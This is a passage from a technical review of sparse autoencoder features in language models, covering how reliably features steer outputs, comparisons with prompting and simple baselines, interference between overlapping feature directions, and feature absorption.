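Hardly any features had one consistent direction of effect. Only 3 of the 239 features linked to in-context operations did, and at most 1.2% of the factual features in any dictionary. The 239 include some features more than once because they were selected on several tasks. Factual features more often had effects confined to a few dimensions. Between 14% and 36% of them did, compared with 3 of the 239 in-context features.

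If an in-context feature helps the model copy whatever word comes next, its effect has to change with the word for the feature to work. Steering it will therefore produce an effect that matches no fixed label, even though neither the dictionary nor the model has mixed any concepts. For the factual features, Hoang and colleagues suggest that ablating "France" might promote Japan in one prompt and shift the model towards Spanish in another, but they offer this as an illustration and did not measure it.

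The largest gap in the evidence is the unlabelled features in the last column. FEGA gave no label to 159 of the 239 in-context features and to between 38% and 62% of the eligible factual ones. These features failed the test for a single direction, but the counts don't show by how much. The threshold is also strict. If the average agreement between pairs of changes were 0.5, each change would still have a cosine of about 0.7 with the average direction, which could be enough for steering. The researchers warn against extending their conclusions about the labelled features to the unlabelled ones.

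The study has other limitations. Its search for factual features selected 12,900 in the ReLU dictionary, about a fifth of the total, so many of them probably have little to do with countries. Scaling every change to length 1 gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one. The study uses matched controls only when it ablates whole sets, and it doesn't compare the features' effect clouds with those of random directions. This makes it hard to say whether SAE features are unusually inconsistent or whether the later layers would scatter any direction this much. The study also covers only one layer of one small model, and it removes features rather than amplifying them, so it provides only indirect evidence about steering.

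### Steering compared with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests both detection and steering. It covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of existing SAE features. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept. The detection test measures how well a method separates the two kinds of text. Its score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

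In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and evaluated it on five others.

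| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered far better than any SAE feature, as did a vector that the researchers trained on labelled examples for both detection and steering. Even the difference in means, which only subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, steered somewhat better than the SAE.

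When Wu and colleagues replaced the feature whose label matched a concept with the one that best detected it, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, was among the best detectors and one of the worst methods for steering. The probe doesn't use an SAE, so a fault in the SAE's dictionary can't explain this gap. A direction can separate texts well because it correlates with a concept, even if the later layers don't use it to produce that concept.

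The benchmark is weaker evidence about SAEs themselves. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. The supervised methods used 144 training examples for each concept, while the SAE method used none and relied on the feature with the matching label. For the smaller Gemma model, the SAEs were trained on the base version, but the researchers steered the version trained to follow instructions. Stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well with every method, so the trade-off between control and damage isn't unique to SAEs.

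### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, a 2025 reply to AxBench, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it generates. On this view, SAEs scored poorly on AxBench because many of the features used were unsuited to steering.

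Their test for an output feature, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, describe it, starts from the decoder direction. The experimenter finds the set of tokens $M$ that the direction most promotes if one skips the later layers and applies it straight to the output. The experimenter then amplifies the feature in the real model and measures the support for those tokens, using the vocabulary size $|V|$:

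$$P(M) = \left(1 - \frac{\min_{t \in M} \mathrm{rank}(t)}{|V|}\right) \max_{t \in M} p(t)$$

The output score is $P(M)$ with the feature amplified minus $P(M)$ without amplification. A high score means that amplifying the feature makes the tokens predicted from its decoder direction more likely in the model's output. The score does not use the texts that activate the feature.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 90 dictionaries of their own, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Selecting features by output score raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.233 on the smaller Gemma 2 model, from 0.171 to 0.292 on Qwen 2.5 and from 0.142 to 0.255 on the larger Gemma. They also propose a simpler criterion, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the probability of the model's most likely next token. Selecting features this way raised the scores to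 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289, in the same order.

They describe the second improvement as 52.52% over the output score, but that figure is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected features. Measured directly against the output score, the average scores are 13% to 41% higher. They also tried several subsets of features for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best, which would inflate the result somewhat.

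The reply is right that selection matters a great deal, since choosing the right features can more than double the score. But we still can't infer a feature's effect from its activations, because the selection depends on testing each feature's effect first. Selection also changes the task. AxBench tests whether a model can be steered towards a given concept, while selection discards the concepts whose features do not steer. Even the selected features scored well below prompting's score in AxBench, though the comparison is rough because the concepts were different.

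The same study tested whether dictionaries with better labels steer better. It measured interpretability with a label-prediction score like that of Paulo and colleagues. Before the researchers selected any features, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, so the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs. After they selected the strongest features with their own criterion, the correlation fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. These correlations compare whole dictionaries, so they do not show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same dictionary.

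Another response is to steer with many features at once. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) examined methods that rank features by how differently they activate on desired and undesired outputs, then steer with the highest-ranked ones. Adding features improved steering at first, but adding more eventually stopped helping or made it worse. In one test, they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. A few of the 32 could have done so by chance, but the result still suggests that a feature's rank is a weak predictor of its effect.

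Liu and colleagues found that some low-ranked features point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the desired behaviour. They therefore add, with less weight, features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. With one ranking method, this raised the success rate for reducing toxic text from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama 2 but made almost no difference in Gemma 2.

Their results also qualify AxBench's findings. Before any such addition, the set of features chosen by difference in mean activation reduced toxic text in 80.8% of cases in Llama 2, compared with 67.9% for a difference in means computed without an SAE. In Gemma 2, the figures were 73.8% and 70.8%. Gemma did slightly better without the SAE on another task, which involved conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge. Sets of features can thus match or beat one of the simple baselines that outperformed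 single features, although this comparison did not include prompting.

### Forecasting side effects

Testing every feature before use takes many runs of the model. Duan examined whether statistics that take less computation can identify the features that will steer the model consistently and with few side effects. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Duan added each feature's decoder direction once, at the last token, in a range of contexts, including some where the feature was normally inactive, and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is the average cosine between the logit change in each context and the mean change. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer's dictionary that change noticeably. The main measure of spread divides this number by the size of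 the effect on the logits.

A feature's stability can be partly predicted from statistics that require no intervention. These include how close the feature's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours, which other features are active with it, and how strongly the direction would affect the logits if the later layers were skipped. When opposite effects are counted as disagreement, a linear regression on these statistics predicted the stability of held-out features with rank correlations of 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia, 0.45 in Llama and 0.40 in Gemma. These predictions were clearly better than those based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active.

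Duan then used the regression to pick features it predicted to be clean or messy, with 25 to 32 in each group, and steered them in new contexts. In GPT-2, the clean group was more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral spread (3.5 against 4.0), though the difference in spread was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia, the clean group was better only on stability, and in Llama only on collateral spread (0.21 against 0.28). In Gemma, the clean group had very slightly less collateral spread, which may partly reflect a difference in the size of the effects. With a dictionary four times as large for Llama, the predictions still beat the baselines, but the practical benefit was less reliable.

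Stability was above 0.8 in Pythia and between 0.5 and 0.6 in GPT-2, but only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, even for the features predicted to be clean. Pythia had one layer left after the intervention, GPT-2 had four, Gemma had 13 and Llama had 15. This pattern fits the idea that later layers scatter a fixed direction, but the models differ in many other ways, and a push of the same nominal size may be much weaker in some of them. The low figure for Gemma also agrees with Hoang and colleagues' ablation results at the same layer.

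The stability measure shows whether steering a feature has the same effect each time, so a feature that always promotes the wrong concept would still score well. The collateral measure relies on a second dictionary, whose features may also be flawed. Most of the tests used only one steering strength.

No single property predicted side effects in every model. In GPT-2, the best predictor was how closely a feature's decoder direction resembled those of its neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Llama and Pythia, it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.39 respectively. Similarity between decoder directions therefore seems to account for some side effects in at least one model, but it is not a general predictor of them.

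## Interference between features with overlapping directions

If two features have overlapping directions, steering one changes the reading of the other. In the worked example, steering "wine" changed the reading of "France". This interference would explain why GPT-2 features with close neighbours tended to have more side effects.

### The size of the shift

Suppose that two decoder directions, $d_i$ and $d_j$, have length 1 and a cosine of $c$. The linear reading of the second feature is $d_j \cdot x$, which measures how far the activation points along its direction. Adding $\alpha$ times the first direction changes this reading to

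$$d_j \cdot (x + \alpha\, d_i) = d_j \cdot x + \alpha c$$

A push of $\alpha$ along one direction changes the reading of the other by $\alpha$ times their cosine. If the cosine is 0.2, a push of 10 raises the other reading by 2. Ablation is a push with $\alpha = -f_i(x)$, so removing a feature with an activation of 3 lowers the other reading by 0.6.

A cosine of 0.2 is well above chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so adding 10 along one would change the reading along the other by only about 0.4. But a dictionary has tens of thousands of features, and some are much closer together than random directions.

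Whether the shift affects the output depends on the later layers. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 3)$, where $r$ is the reading of the second feature. If $r$ starts at 0, a push of 10 raises it to 2 and the neuron outputs 0. A push of 20 raises it to 4 and the neuron outputs 1. If the text has already raised $r$ to 2, a push of 10 is enough to produce the same output. Because of the threshold, side effects can appear suddenly as the steering gets stronger. A JumpReLU with the same threshold would make the change more abrupt, because a reading of 4 would produce an output of 4 instead of 1.

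This arithmetic could also explain why Llama named soccer first when Ronge and colleagues steered it towards tennis. Suppose the logits start at 5 for "baseball", 4.5 for "soccer" and 3 for "tennis". Each unit of steering adds 2 to "tennis" and, because of an overlap of 0.5, 1 to "soccer". At a strength of 1, soccer leads with 5.5 and the other two have 5. At a strength of 2, tennis leads soccer by 7 to 6.5. These numbers are invented and nobody measured the overlap, but they show how an off-target token can overtake the others first, even though steering raises it less than the target, if it starts with a higher logit than the target.

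The cosine between decoder directions is only a rough guide to interference, because an SAE computes feature activations with its encoder. The exact shift in a feature's encoder input is $\alpha\, e_j \cdot d_i$. In the example of France and wine, the effect goes only one way. Adding France doesn't change the wine reading, because wine's encoder vector is orthogonal to France's decoder direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK feature can have the right decoder direction but almost never be active, because other features have larger values. A low cosine doesn't rule out interference, because two features that each overlap little with a third can still activate it together, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out.

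### Features with close neighbours

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used the same calculation to predict how much steering a feature needs. They selected between 75 and 300 features related to refusing harmful requests in each of several layers and models. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. Features with closer neighbours tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between the required coefficient and the average cosine with the 50 nearest features was -0.55 in one layer of the larger Gemma 2 model, -0.29 in the same-numbered layer of the smaller one, and about -0.2 in two layers of Llama 3.1. The correlation disappeared in the deepest layer they tested in the smaller Gemma.

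Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing a crowded feature also raises its neighbours, which helps if they represent the same behaviour. But they did not measure whether the neighbours became more active or whether anything besides refusal changed. Crowded features may instead point more directly towards whatever makes the model refuse. The keyword classifier used to measure refusal also missed more than 40% of refusals.

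Duan measured changes in other features. A regression using only the dictionary's geometry predicted how many later features would change noticeably, with rank correlations of 0.54 in Llama, 0.51 in GPT-2 and 0.33 in Gemma. In Pythia the correlation was only 0.09, although Pythia's features were among the most crowded.

### When overlap is worth its cost

Elhage and colleagues attribute a model's use of overlapping directions to a balance between two terms in the loss. Storing an additional concept lowers the loss, but the interference it causes raises it.

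Their smallest example has two concepts and one dimension. Each concept is present with probability $p$, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. If the network stores only the first concept and always outputs zero for the second, its expected squared error is $p/3$. It can instead store the two concepts in opposite directions, as $h = x_1 - x_2$, and recover them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. When only one is present, the recovery is perfect, because the ReLU turns the negative reading of the other into zero. The method fails only when both are present, and the expected error works out as

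$$p^2 \cdot 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min(x_1, x_2)^2\right] = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

where the average is over cases in which both are present. If each concept is present a tenth of the time, sharing the dimension has a tenth of the error. If both are nearly always present, sharing gains almost nothing. In Elhage and colleagues' trained networks, the change from one solution to the other was abrupt.

The ReLU is essential to this. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for the same problem, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variance of both concepts as they become rare, while the best linear decoder recovers only half.

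With more concepts and dimensions, Elhage and colleagues' networks first stored concepts in opposite pairs as the concepts became rarer, starting with the less important ones. When the concepts were rarer still, some directions also overlapped positively. A ReLU alone does not remove positive interference, but a negative offset before it can cancel small amounts. These offsets are learned to suit the interference that occurs on the training data. Steering a feature to several times its normal maximum creates interference that the offsets were not trained to cancel, which may be why side effects increase with steering strength.

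Opposite directions also make negative steering particularly risky. Steering one concept upwards lowers the reading of its opposite, and the ReLU hides this drop, but steering it downwards raises the opposite concept. Surkov and colleagues' blue and orange style feature might be an example, although a single concept that runs from blue to orange would look the same.

### Which concepts overlap

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) found that the way a network arranges concepts depends on which ones occur together. The networks kept correlated concepts at right angles if there was enough room. With less room, they placed these concepts side by side, so that any interference was positive. With even less, they merged the concepts and stored only their combined strength. Concepts that never occurred together were the most likely to overlap, especially in opposite directions, because the network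 never had to read both at once.

This would suggest that overlapping concepts are mostly unrelated, but real text complicates the picture. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words present in passages of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The reconstruction of word $i$ is

$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

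where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, $w_i$ is its direction and $b_i$ is an offset. The sum is the interference from other words. If these words tend to occur with word $i$, the interference supplies part of the correct answer instead of adding noise. In the trained networks, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas" in this way.

When Prieto and colleagues compressed the vocabulary into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but became clear again when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language models. Using correlations to rebuild the words requires smaller weights than giving each word its own direction and filtering out the interference.

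Steering "December" may therefore raise "Christmas" because the model uses the overlap, not because it ran out of space. The contribution is useful on ordinary text, where other words help to correct it. In the small networks, the interference on "Christmas" cancelled out if all twelve months were present, but steering one word alone leaves out the others that would balance it.

Correlations between concepts also affect whether different models overlap the same ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares toy networks trained from ten random starting points. When the concepts were uncorrelated, the overlapping pairs mostly differed between networks, and the average correlation between the networks' patterns of cosines was about 0.17. When correlations linked all the concepts, the figure was between 0.80 and 0.92. Two language models trained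 on similar text could therefore have many of the same overlaps, including ones that look odd to people.

### Connections that serve no function

Overlap affects the connections between features as well as their readings. The direct effect of one feature on another in a later layer depends on a virtual weight, which in the simplest case is the product $e_j \cdot d_i$ from the calculation above. Features far outnumber dimensions, so these weights cannot all be set independently, and some will be large even if the connection serves no function in the model.

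Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such by-products interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They give two definitions that do not always agree. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight and its value in an ideal, larger network without superposition. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss, which means the weight was useless or harmful.

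The researchers trained two networks to compress 100 concepts into 20 dimensions, starting from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex example, with 128 concepts in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

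In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found an interference weight in a one-layer, 2.9-million-parameter language model that they had trained. When the model completed the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the direct path from the token "IN" to the logits most strongly promoted "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight between the two tokens affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths normally outweigh it. On average, it affected the output about a thousandth as much as the most effective weights from "IN".

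This example involves only tokens and logits, with no SAE, so a faulty dictionary cannot explain it. Strengthening the "IN" direction should also raise the logit of "utions", which would look like an inexplicable side effect, but the researchers did not try steering the model.

They measured how much each virtual weight affected the output and whether removing it raised or lowered the loss. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a large weight is not necessarily one that the model uses. For one Chinese-text feature, the largest weights were useful and easy to understand. The weights with the most effect on the output were nearly all useful. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Some of these weights may still be slightly useful, so they are not necessarily all interference. In a random sample,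 about 48% of weights lowered the loss on average.

The model had only one layer and no normalisation. For the neurons, the researchers used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. Testing every weight took too much computation even in this model. The study therefore shows that interference weights exist, but not how often they cause side effects in models of ordinary size.

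### Steering with apparently unrelated features

*Signal in the Noise* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) reports the most direct test of overlap in language models. Gong, Lai and colleagues tested whether steering a feature moves the output towards a second feature that overlaps with it but has an unrelated meaning. They sampled 480 target features in GPT-2 small and 180 in Pythia-70M, using public dictionaries with 32,768 features for each part of each layer they examined.

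For each target, they drew partner features from five bands of overlap, ranging from a decoder cosine of 0 to 0.1 to one above 0.4. This gave about 7,200 partners in GPT-2 and 2,700 in Pythia. To find partners with unrelated meanings, they clustered text embeddings of labels written by GPT-4o-mini and chose partners from a different cluster than the target.

A language model then wrote incomplete sentences that the target's most activating token could plausibly finish. Gong and colleagues steered with each partner at strengths from -20 to 20 and measured how far this shifted the predicted tokens towards those that most activate the target. The measure gives partial credit to tokens with similar embeddings. They compared the results with those from steering with random features and with the target itself.

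Steering with unrelated partners shifted the output towards the target, and the effect grew with overlap. This held under stricter thresholds for relatedness and in a regression that controlled for the similarity of the labels. Interventions based on overlaps shared by the two small models could also shift the outputs of larger models, at least for some kinds of concept.

The test nearly guarantees some of the increase with overlap. If a partner has a cosine of 0.4 with the target, steering with it at 20 adds 8 units along the target's direction and about 18 units at right angles to it. If the target's direction affects the output, the partner should too, unless the perpendicular component cancels the effect. The result confirms that the effect of the shared component persists through the later layers often enough to show up in the average. It also shows that an experimenter could not anticipate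 this effect from the labels alone.

Gong and colleagues kept the steering strength that gave the greatest improvement for each sentence, which weakens the evidence because it inflates every average. They also allowed both positive and negative strengths, so the result does not show that the target moved in the direction the cosine predicts. A test with one fixed positive strength would be more convincing. The features in the highest band are also unusual, because few features overlap this much with any other.

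The effects were about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2 than in Pythia on the main measure. Many GPT-2 targets had little effect even when steered directly, and the gap fell to a factor of about ten after the researchers removed such targets in both models. GPT-2 has more layers than Pythia, which might weaken the effect, although Gemma 2 has even more layers and showed a larger effect than GPT-2 in a smaller test. All three models had comparable effects at high overlap on a second measure, which counts only the probability of the target's own tokens, so much of the difference may come from the main measure.

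The strong effects in Pythia could be consistent with Duan's finding that geometry barely predicted side effects in that model. Duan counted how many features changed, while Gong and colleagues chose a specific partner and measured its effect on one target. Overlap could predict that effect without predicting how many features change.

### Whether the concepts are really unrelated

The test assumes that two features are unrelated if their labels are not similar. This is a weak assumption, because labels can be wrong or leave out part of what activates a feature. In one of Gong and colleagues' own examples, a feature for playing cards overlaps with a feature for authors of economic studies. The labels have little in common, but one of the authors is called Card, so the two features share a token. In another example, a feature active on "acher" overlaps with a feature for minimum wage researchers,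 including Wascher.

In one layer of Pythia, about 90% of feature pairs had a label similarity below the loosest threshold, 0.4, but only 14% were below the strictest, 0.15. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern at every threshold and with labels from a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, so one model's wording is unlikely to have caused the result. But both sets of labels could miss the same relation between features, and controlling for label similarity cannot correct for that.

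DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini checked for hidden relations in 459,229 pairs of features that overlapped strongly in both small models and had dissimilar labels. The judges were given each feature's label and the texts that most activated it. At least one judge found a plausible relation in 27.7% of the pairs. The two applied very different standards, with DeepSeek finding relations in 9.5% of the pairs and GPT-5-mini in 26.8%. Their agreement beyond chance was low, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.41 for the Pythia pairs and 0.22 for the GPT-2 pairs.

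The 27.7% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges would find relations between features that barely overlap. To address this, a second test compared 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with pairs that had similarly related labels but little overlap, and GPT-5-mini chose which pair was more closely related. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Overlap therefore carries some information about meaning that is not in the labels, though GPT-5-mini could recognise little of it.

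The question remains open for most of the pairs. Gong and colleagues suggest that some overlaps reflect associations that people would not easily notice. Neither judge found a relation between a "Beethoven" feature and one for expressions of frustration, but the researchers point out that texts about Beethoven often discuss his deafness and suffering. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the pair, and almost any two concepts have some such link. The researchers leave tests with human judges to future work.

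In presenting the paper, Gong and colleagues say that superposition in large language models is not random. The overlaps shared by two models support this, and the toy experiments with correlated concepts show how non-random overlap could arise. But a shared overlap may not be meaningful by itself. Two networks could both place a pair of concepts close together because of how each concept relates to many others, or because the two concepts never occur together and so overlapping them causes little interference.

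The source of the overlap is also uncertain. Gong and colleagues measured cosines between decoder directions, and an SAE can itself create overlap by merging concepts that occur together. They acknowledge that SAEs trained with different settings can learn different features. Their experiments show that pushing activations along one decoder direction can produce the output associated with another, but they do not show that the model stores the two concepts in overlapping directions.

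## Features that take over part of another feature's concept

An SAE can create overlap between its own decoder directions through absorption, in which a specific feature takes over a general concept in the cases it covers, and the general feature does not activate there. For example, a "starts with S" feature might activate on nearly every word beginning with S except "short", because the feature for "short" also encodes the first letter. An experimenter who trusts the labels will then get unexpected results from both features.

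### Splitting and absorption

Absorption is a variant of splitting, which is when one feature divides into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of splitting from Gemma Scope, Google's open set of dictionaries for Gemma 2. One of these dictionaries has separate features for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and tokens that start with uppercase "L", instead of a single feature for both. This split does little harm, since both features are easy to find and can be labelled accurately.

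Splitting can cause more trouble if it leaves no feature for the general concept. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the model may use that concept. Each specific feature's decoder direction then includes the punctuation direction.

In absorption, a general feature remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Bussmann and colleagues found a case in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", and a separate "Lily" feature did instead. "Female words" would still describe the texts that activate the general feature, so a label based on those texts would not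 reveal the exception.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

Let $s$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $t$ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An ordinary S word has the activation $x = s$, and the word "short" has $x = s + t$. A dictionary with one feature for each concept has the decoder directions $d_1 = s$ and $d_2 = t$. On "short", both features have value 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.

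Now suppose that the second feature's direction combines both concepts:

$$d_1 = s, \quad d_2 = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad e_1 = s - t, \quad e_2 = \sqrt{2}\,t$$

On "short", the first feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}\big((s-t)\cdot(s+t)\big) = 0$ and the second's is $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction, $\sqrt{2}\,d_2 = s + t$, is still exact, but the penalty is now only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Absorption therefore lowers the loss whenever "short" occurs and changes nothing for other S words. This works because "short" always starts with S. If the concept $t$ could also occur without $s$, the combined feature would wrongly add $s$ to the reconstruction in those cases, and the resulting error would offset some of the reduction in the penalty.

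Chanin and colleagues prove a gradual version of this. They set $e_1 = s - \delta t$ and $d_2 = t + \delta s$, with $\delta$ running from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and show that the reconstruction is exact for every value of $\delta$. Their penalty ignores the length of the decoder directions, so the penalty on "short" is $2 - \delta$, which falls from 2 to 1. If the penalty counts length, it is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41. In both cases the penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ increases, so training can move towards absorption in small steps.

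A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty. Absorption instead frees one of the $k$ places for another feature, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument by training SAEs on artificial data with four concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two concepts. In a larger example, absorption also appeared with BatchTopK, a form of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch, so the number can vary between tokens.

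The general feature sometimes stays partly active when the specific one is active. When the researchers slightly varied the strength of the general concept, its feature activated alongside the specific one at about 0.22 instead of 1, and was inactive if the concept was weaker than usual. They call this partial absorption. A milder form appeared when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, with the general feature's activation falling from 1 to 0.67 when both concepts were present.

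### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in real language models, Chanin and colleagues used first letters, because each word has exactly one. They gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations to identify which words the model represents as starting with that letter. They then compared each probe with the SAE feature whose encoder vector was most similar to it.

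No dictionary matched the probes. In dictionaries with few active features per token, the letter features were usually right when active but missed many words. They missed fewer words in dictionaries with many active features per token, but were also active on wrong ones.

One dictionary for layer 3 has a "starts with S" feature that detects S words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of S words detected, and a perfect score is 1. The feature does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. A feature for variants of "short" activates instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

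Ablating the "short" feature lowered the logit of "S" relative to the other letters by more than 6, while ablating any other feature had an effect of less than 0.5. The researchers then removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S component of the "short" feature to answer.

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues had to separate them from ordinary splitting. They used k-sparse probing, which trains a probe on only $k$ features. To choose those features, they trained a probe on all features with a penalty on its weights and kept the $k$ features with the largest weights. They increased $k$ from 1 to 15 and counted an additional feature as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second feature raised the score by about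 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01, so they counted the concept as split across two features.

A word counts as absorbed if it meets three conditions:

- The probe classifies it correctly, but all the features in the letter's split are silent.
- The feature whose ablation most reduces the correct letter's lead has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
- That feature's effect is larger than the next feature's by at least 1.0.

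The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The cosine condition is weak, because a random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of this size of Gemma 2 would pass it about one time in nine. The test is selective mainly because of the ablation condition, which is strict enough that the researchers consider the rate an underestimate. The ablation condition misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the letter. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes the answer.

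Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Both results fit the derivation, since a wider dictionary has room for more single-word features and a tighter limit on activity increases the benefit of keeping a feature inactive. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers.

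### Later measurements

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the test into part of a standard benchmark and applied it to more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. They replaced ablation with a direct measure of how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction, $p$:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

This method works at every layer and can detect partial absorption or several features absorbing the same concept. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes it as more consistent across layers than the original method. But it gives weaker evidence about the model, because a feature can contribute to a direction that later layers do not use.

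The benchmark showed the same pattern for sparsity. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) concludes from its results that dictionaries with few active features tend to have high absorption scores.

First letters are a special case because few concepts have such a strict hierarchy. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2 and reports two measures. Mean absorption is the average share of the probe's direction that other features supply. Full absorption requires the main features to be inactive and one other feature to supply at least 40% of that direction. Having both measures is useful because a feature that activates too weakly on many words needs a different correction from one that fails to activate on a few.

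Small differences in these scores may not mean much. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of SAEBench's other tests on four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary, each trained from three random starting points. Differences between the variants clearly exceeded random variation on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those measured reconstruction. Chanin left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific problem instead of measuring general quality, so the amount of noise in absorption scores remains unclear.

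### Effects on ablation and steering

Absorption makes ablating a feature remove less or more than its label suggests. In the example above, the "starts with S" feature has an activation of 0 on "short", so ablating it changes nothing and the model can still give the right letter. Ablating the "short" feature removes $\sqrt{2}\,d_2 = s + t$, so the model loses both the word and its first letter. An experimenter who relied on the labels would conclude that the S feature has no role in spelling "short" and that the "short" feature has an unexplained effect on spelling.

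Steering has a similar problem, because adding $\alpha$ times the "short" direction also adds about $0.71\alpha$ of "starts with S". Since $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a cosine of 0.71, this looks the same as the interference in the previous section, but here the model's own directions are at right angles and the SAE created the overlap.

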